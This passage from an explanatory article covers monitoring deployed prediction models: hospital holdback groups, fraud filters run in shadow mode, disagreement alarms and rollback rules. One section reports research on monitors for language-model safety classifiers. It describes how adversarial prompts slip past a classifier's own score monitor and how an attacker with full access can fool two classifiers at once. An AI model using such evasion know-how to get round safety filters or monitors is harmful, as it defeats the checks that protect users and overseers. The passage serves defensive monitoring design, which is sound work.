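In the example with 100 flagged patients, the hospital could withhold a random 10% of alerts while doctors continue usual care. If usual care doesn't include the extra treatment, about 40% of patients whose alerts are withheld deteriorate, compared with 20% of those whose alerts are sent. The model's precision is therefore still 40%, and the treatment works. With about 50 patients in the first group and 450 in the second, the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but about 10 of those 50 would deteriorate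 when an alert could have prevented it.

The main objection to holdback groups is that the people in them go without the system's benefit. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that having no holdback group is often worse. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If a hospital retrains the score on women who took aspirin because of it, the new version may underestimate the risk for everyone. With a holdback group, the hospital trains the new version on women for whom it never calculated a score, and only those women go without the score's benefit.

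Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total loss from this approach grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the loss would be at most about four times as large. With an approach that leaves a lasting error in the score, it would be eight times as large, because the error affects every patient. This makes holdback groups more attractive for a national screening programme than for a single small hospital. It doesn't settle whether the women in the group should have to consent.

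The group has to be chosen at random. Patients who got an alert but no treatment are not a substitute, because doctors had some reason for not treating them.

A milder form of random release is enough when the model only suggests skipping a step. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers alerts that advise doctors not to order a blood test whose result the model can already predict. The method withholds some of these alerts at random and reweights those cases in the same way. These patients get a blood test they may not need, which does them little harm.

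For fraud, a holdback group of individual cards has the same interference problem as a small live trial. An old filter that still decides 5% of payments would seem about 9 points better. If a whole country keeps the old filter instead, it would catch 77% of fraud there, compared with 78% in the countries that switched.

Evaluators have to choose their comparison before they see the results. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) simulates a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions and compares six ways of monitoring it, combining three criteria with two sources of data. The six perform differently, so a hospital that chooses among them after seeing the results can choose the one whose result it prefers.

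### Disagreement as an alarm

The company has to wait for outcomes, but it can count disagreements between the live filter and the old one the same day. In the invented example, the old filter would block 40 payments a day that the new one lets through, 12 of them fraudulent. If thieves learn to get round the new filter and these frauds rise from 12 to 42 a day, the daily count rises from 40 to 70. Chance alone would rarely take the count above 60, so the company could set an alarm at that level.

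The alarm doesn't show which filter is right, since 28 of the 70 payments came from honest customers. But all 70 went through, so the company will eventually learn their outcomes without releasing any extra payments.

The best recent evidence on such alarms concerns safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests to language models. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) first tested a simpler alarm that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample and goes off if the two distributions differ too much. In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, it took about 40 messages on average to detect the change.

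These runs are easier than real use because the traffic switched suddenly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong also stresses that the test measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. On a more varied mix of harmless messages, the false-alarm rate of one classifier's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A company would have to set the threshold on its own traffic, which shadow mode is a good way to collect.

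An alarm based on the live model's own scores also rarely detects deliberate evasion, because a successful attack makes a harmful message look safe and the scores look normal. When Leong fed one classifier a stream of prompts built to fool it, the classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

A second model helps because the attacker hasn't tuned the message to fool it. Llama Guard, used as a second classifier, flagged 37 (76%) of 49 attacks that the first classifier scored as safe. But an attacker who knows about the second model can tune the message to fool both. With full access to two related classifiers, such an attacker got both scores below the alarm level on 11 of 20 prompts. When both models already judged a message harmful, disagreement between them flagged only 1 case in 50, but this matters little if the filter blocks the message anyway.

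The samples are small, and Leong has withdrawn or corrected several figures from an earlier version of the paper. Still, the results support using disagreement as a tripwire against attackers who don't know the tripwire exists. The old fraud filter is a weaker tripwire than a secret filter would be, because thieves spent years learning to beat the old one and may still know how to evade it.

The second model can also fail without anyone noticing. Leong found that three reasoning models limited to 16 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer gave no valid scores in 100 attempts each. Software that treats an empty answer as a default score would record normal operation. The company should therefore count missing scores as failures and raise an alarm when they accumulate.

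### Late outcomes and rules for going back

The catch rate for recent weeks usually looks too high because customers have not yet reported all the missed fraud. The new filter catches 234 of 300 frauds a day, or 78%. If customers have reported only half of the 66 missed frauds after two weeks, the company counts 234 caught and 33 missed, a catch rate of 88%. That rate will fall as more reports arrive. The company can avoid this problem by comparing payments of the same age, for example by calculating each week's catch rate 60 days after the payments, in both the shadow run and live use.

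The company can't wait 60 days to react to a broken filter, so it should keep the same-day limits from the live trial, which automatically switch payments back to the old filter. A decline in the catch rate calls for a slower rule based on complete outcomes. Running the old filter in shadow mode also makes it easier to switch back quickly, because engineers will notice if one of its data feeds breaks.

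Going back to the old filter whenever it scores higher is a mistake, because thieves would adapt to it again. The old filter now catches 88% and the new one 78%, but after thieves adapted, the old one would catch only 77%.

A better rule subtracts the drop in performance expected from being live. If the company's trial at several traffic shares put that drop at 11 points, the old filter is the better choice only if it leads by more than 11 points while running silently. To allow for error, the rule might require a lead of at least 14 points for four weeks in a row. This threshold should be higher if thieves find the old filter easier to learn than the new one, and lower if they find it harder.

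Hospitals need a different rule, because a drop in accuracy may mean that patients are doing better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that withdrawing a model because its AUC fell could harm patients if the model was helping them. They criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor mainly predictive performance. A safer rule would be to withdraw the model if patients do worse than a held-back group by a stated margin, or if a group that now gets less treatment starts to do worse than before.

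People should agree on these numbers before launch, and on who makes the decision and how long it can take. After launch, the team that built the new model will find reasons to wait, while critics of the model find reasons to return to the old one.

### From pattern to next check

Several causes can act at once, as drift and adaptation did in the payment example, so each pattern below suggests where to look first.

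| Pattern seen | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The live model gets worse, and the old model improves once it is silent | People have adapted to the live model | Repeat the comparison until the gap is steady, and look at a third model that was never live |
| Both models get worse by the same amount | Drift | Compare recent cases with older ones, then test a retrained model |
| The silent model looks better from the first day after the switch | Missing outcomes for blocked cases | Score both models again using randomly released cases |
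| The live model does worse than the same model in the test software, on the same cases | A technical fault | Look for timeouts, missing data and mismatched versions |
| Warnings are right less often, and fewer people come to harm | Treatment is working | Compare with a held-back group and measure how often staff act on warnings |
| Warnings are right less often, and as many people come to harm as before | The model has declined, or the treatment doesn't work | Measure precision in a held-back group |
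| Accuracy is steady or rising, and one group does worse | A self-fulfilling prediction | Compare that group's treatment before and after launch |
| The live and old models disagree more often | Evasion, or a new kind of case | Review a random sample of the disagreements |
| The latest weeks always look best | Late outcomes | Compare weeks at the same age |
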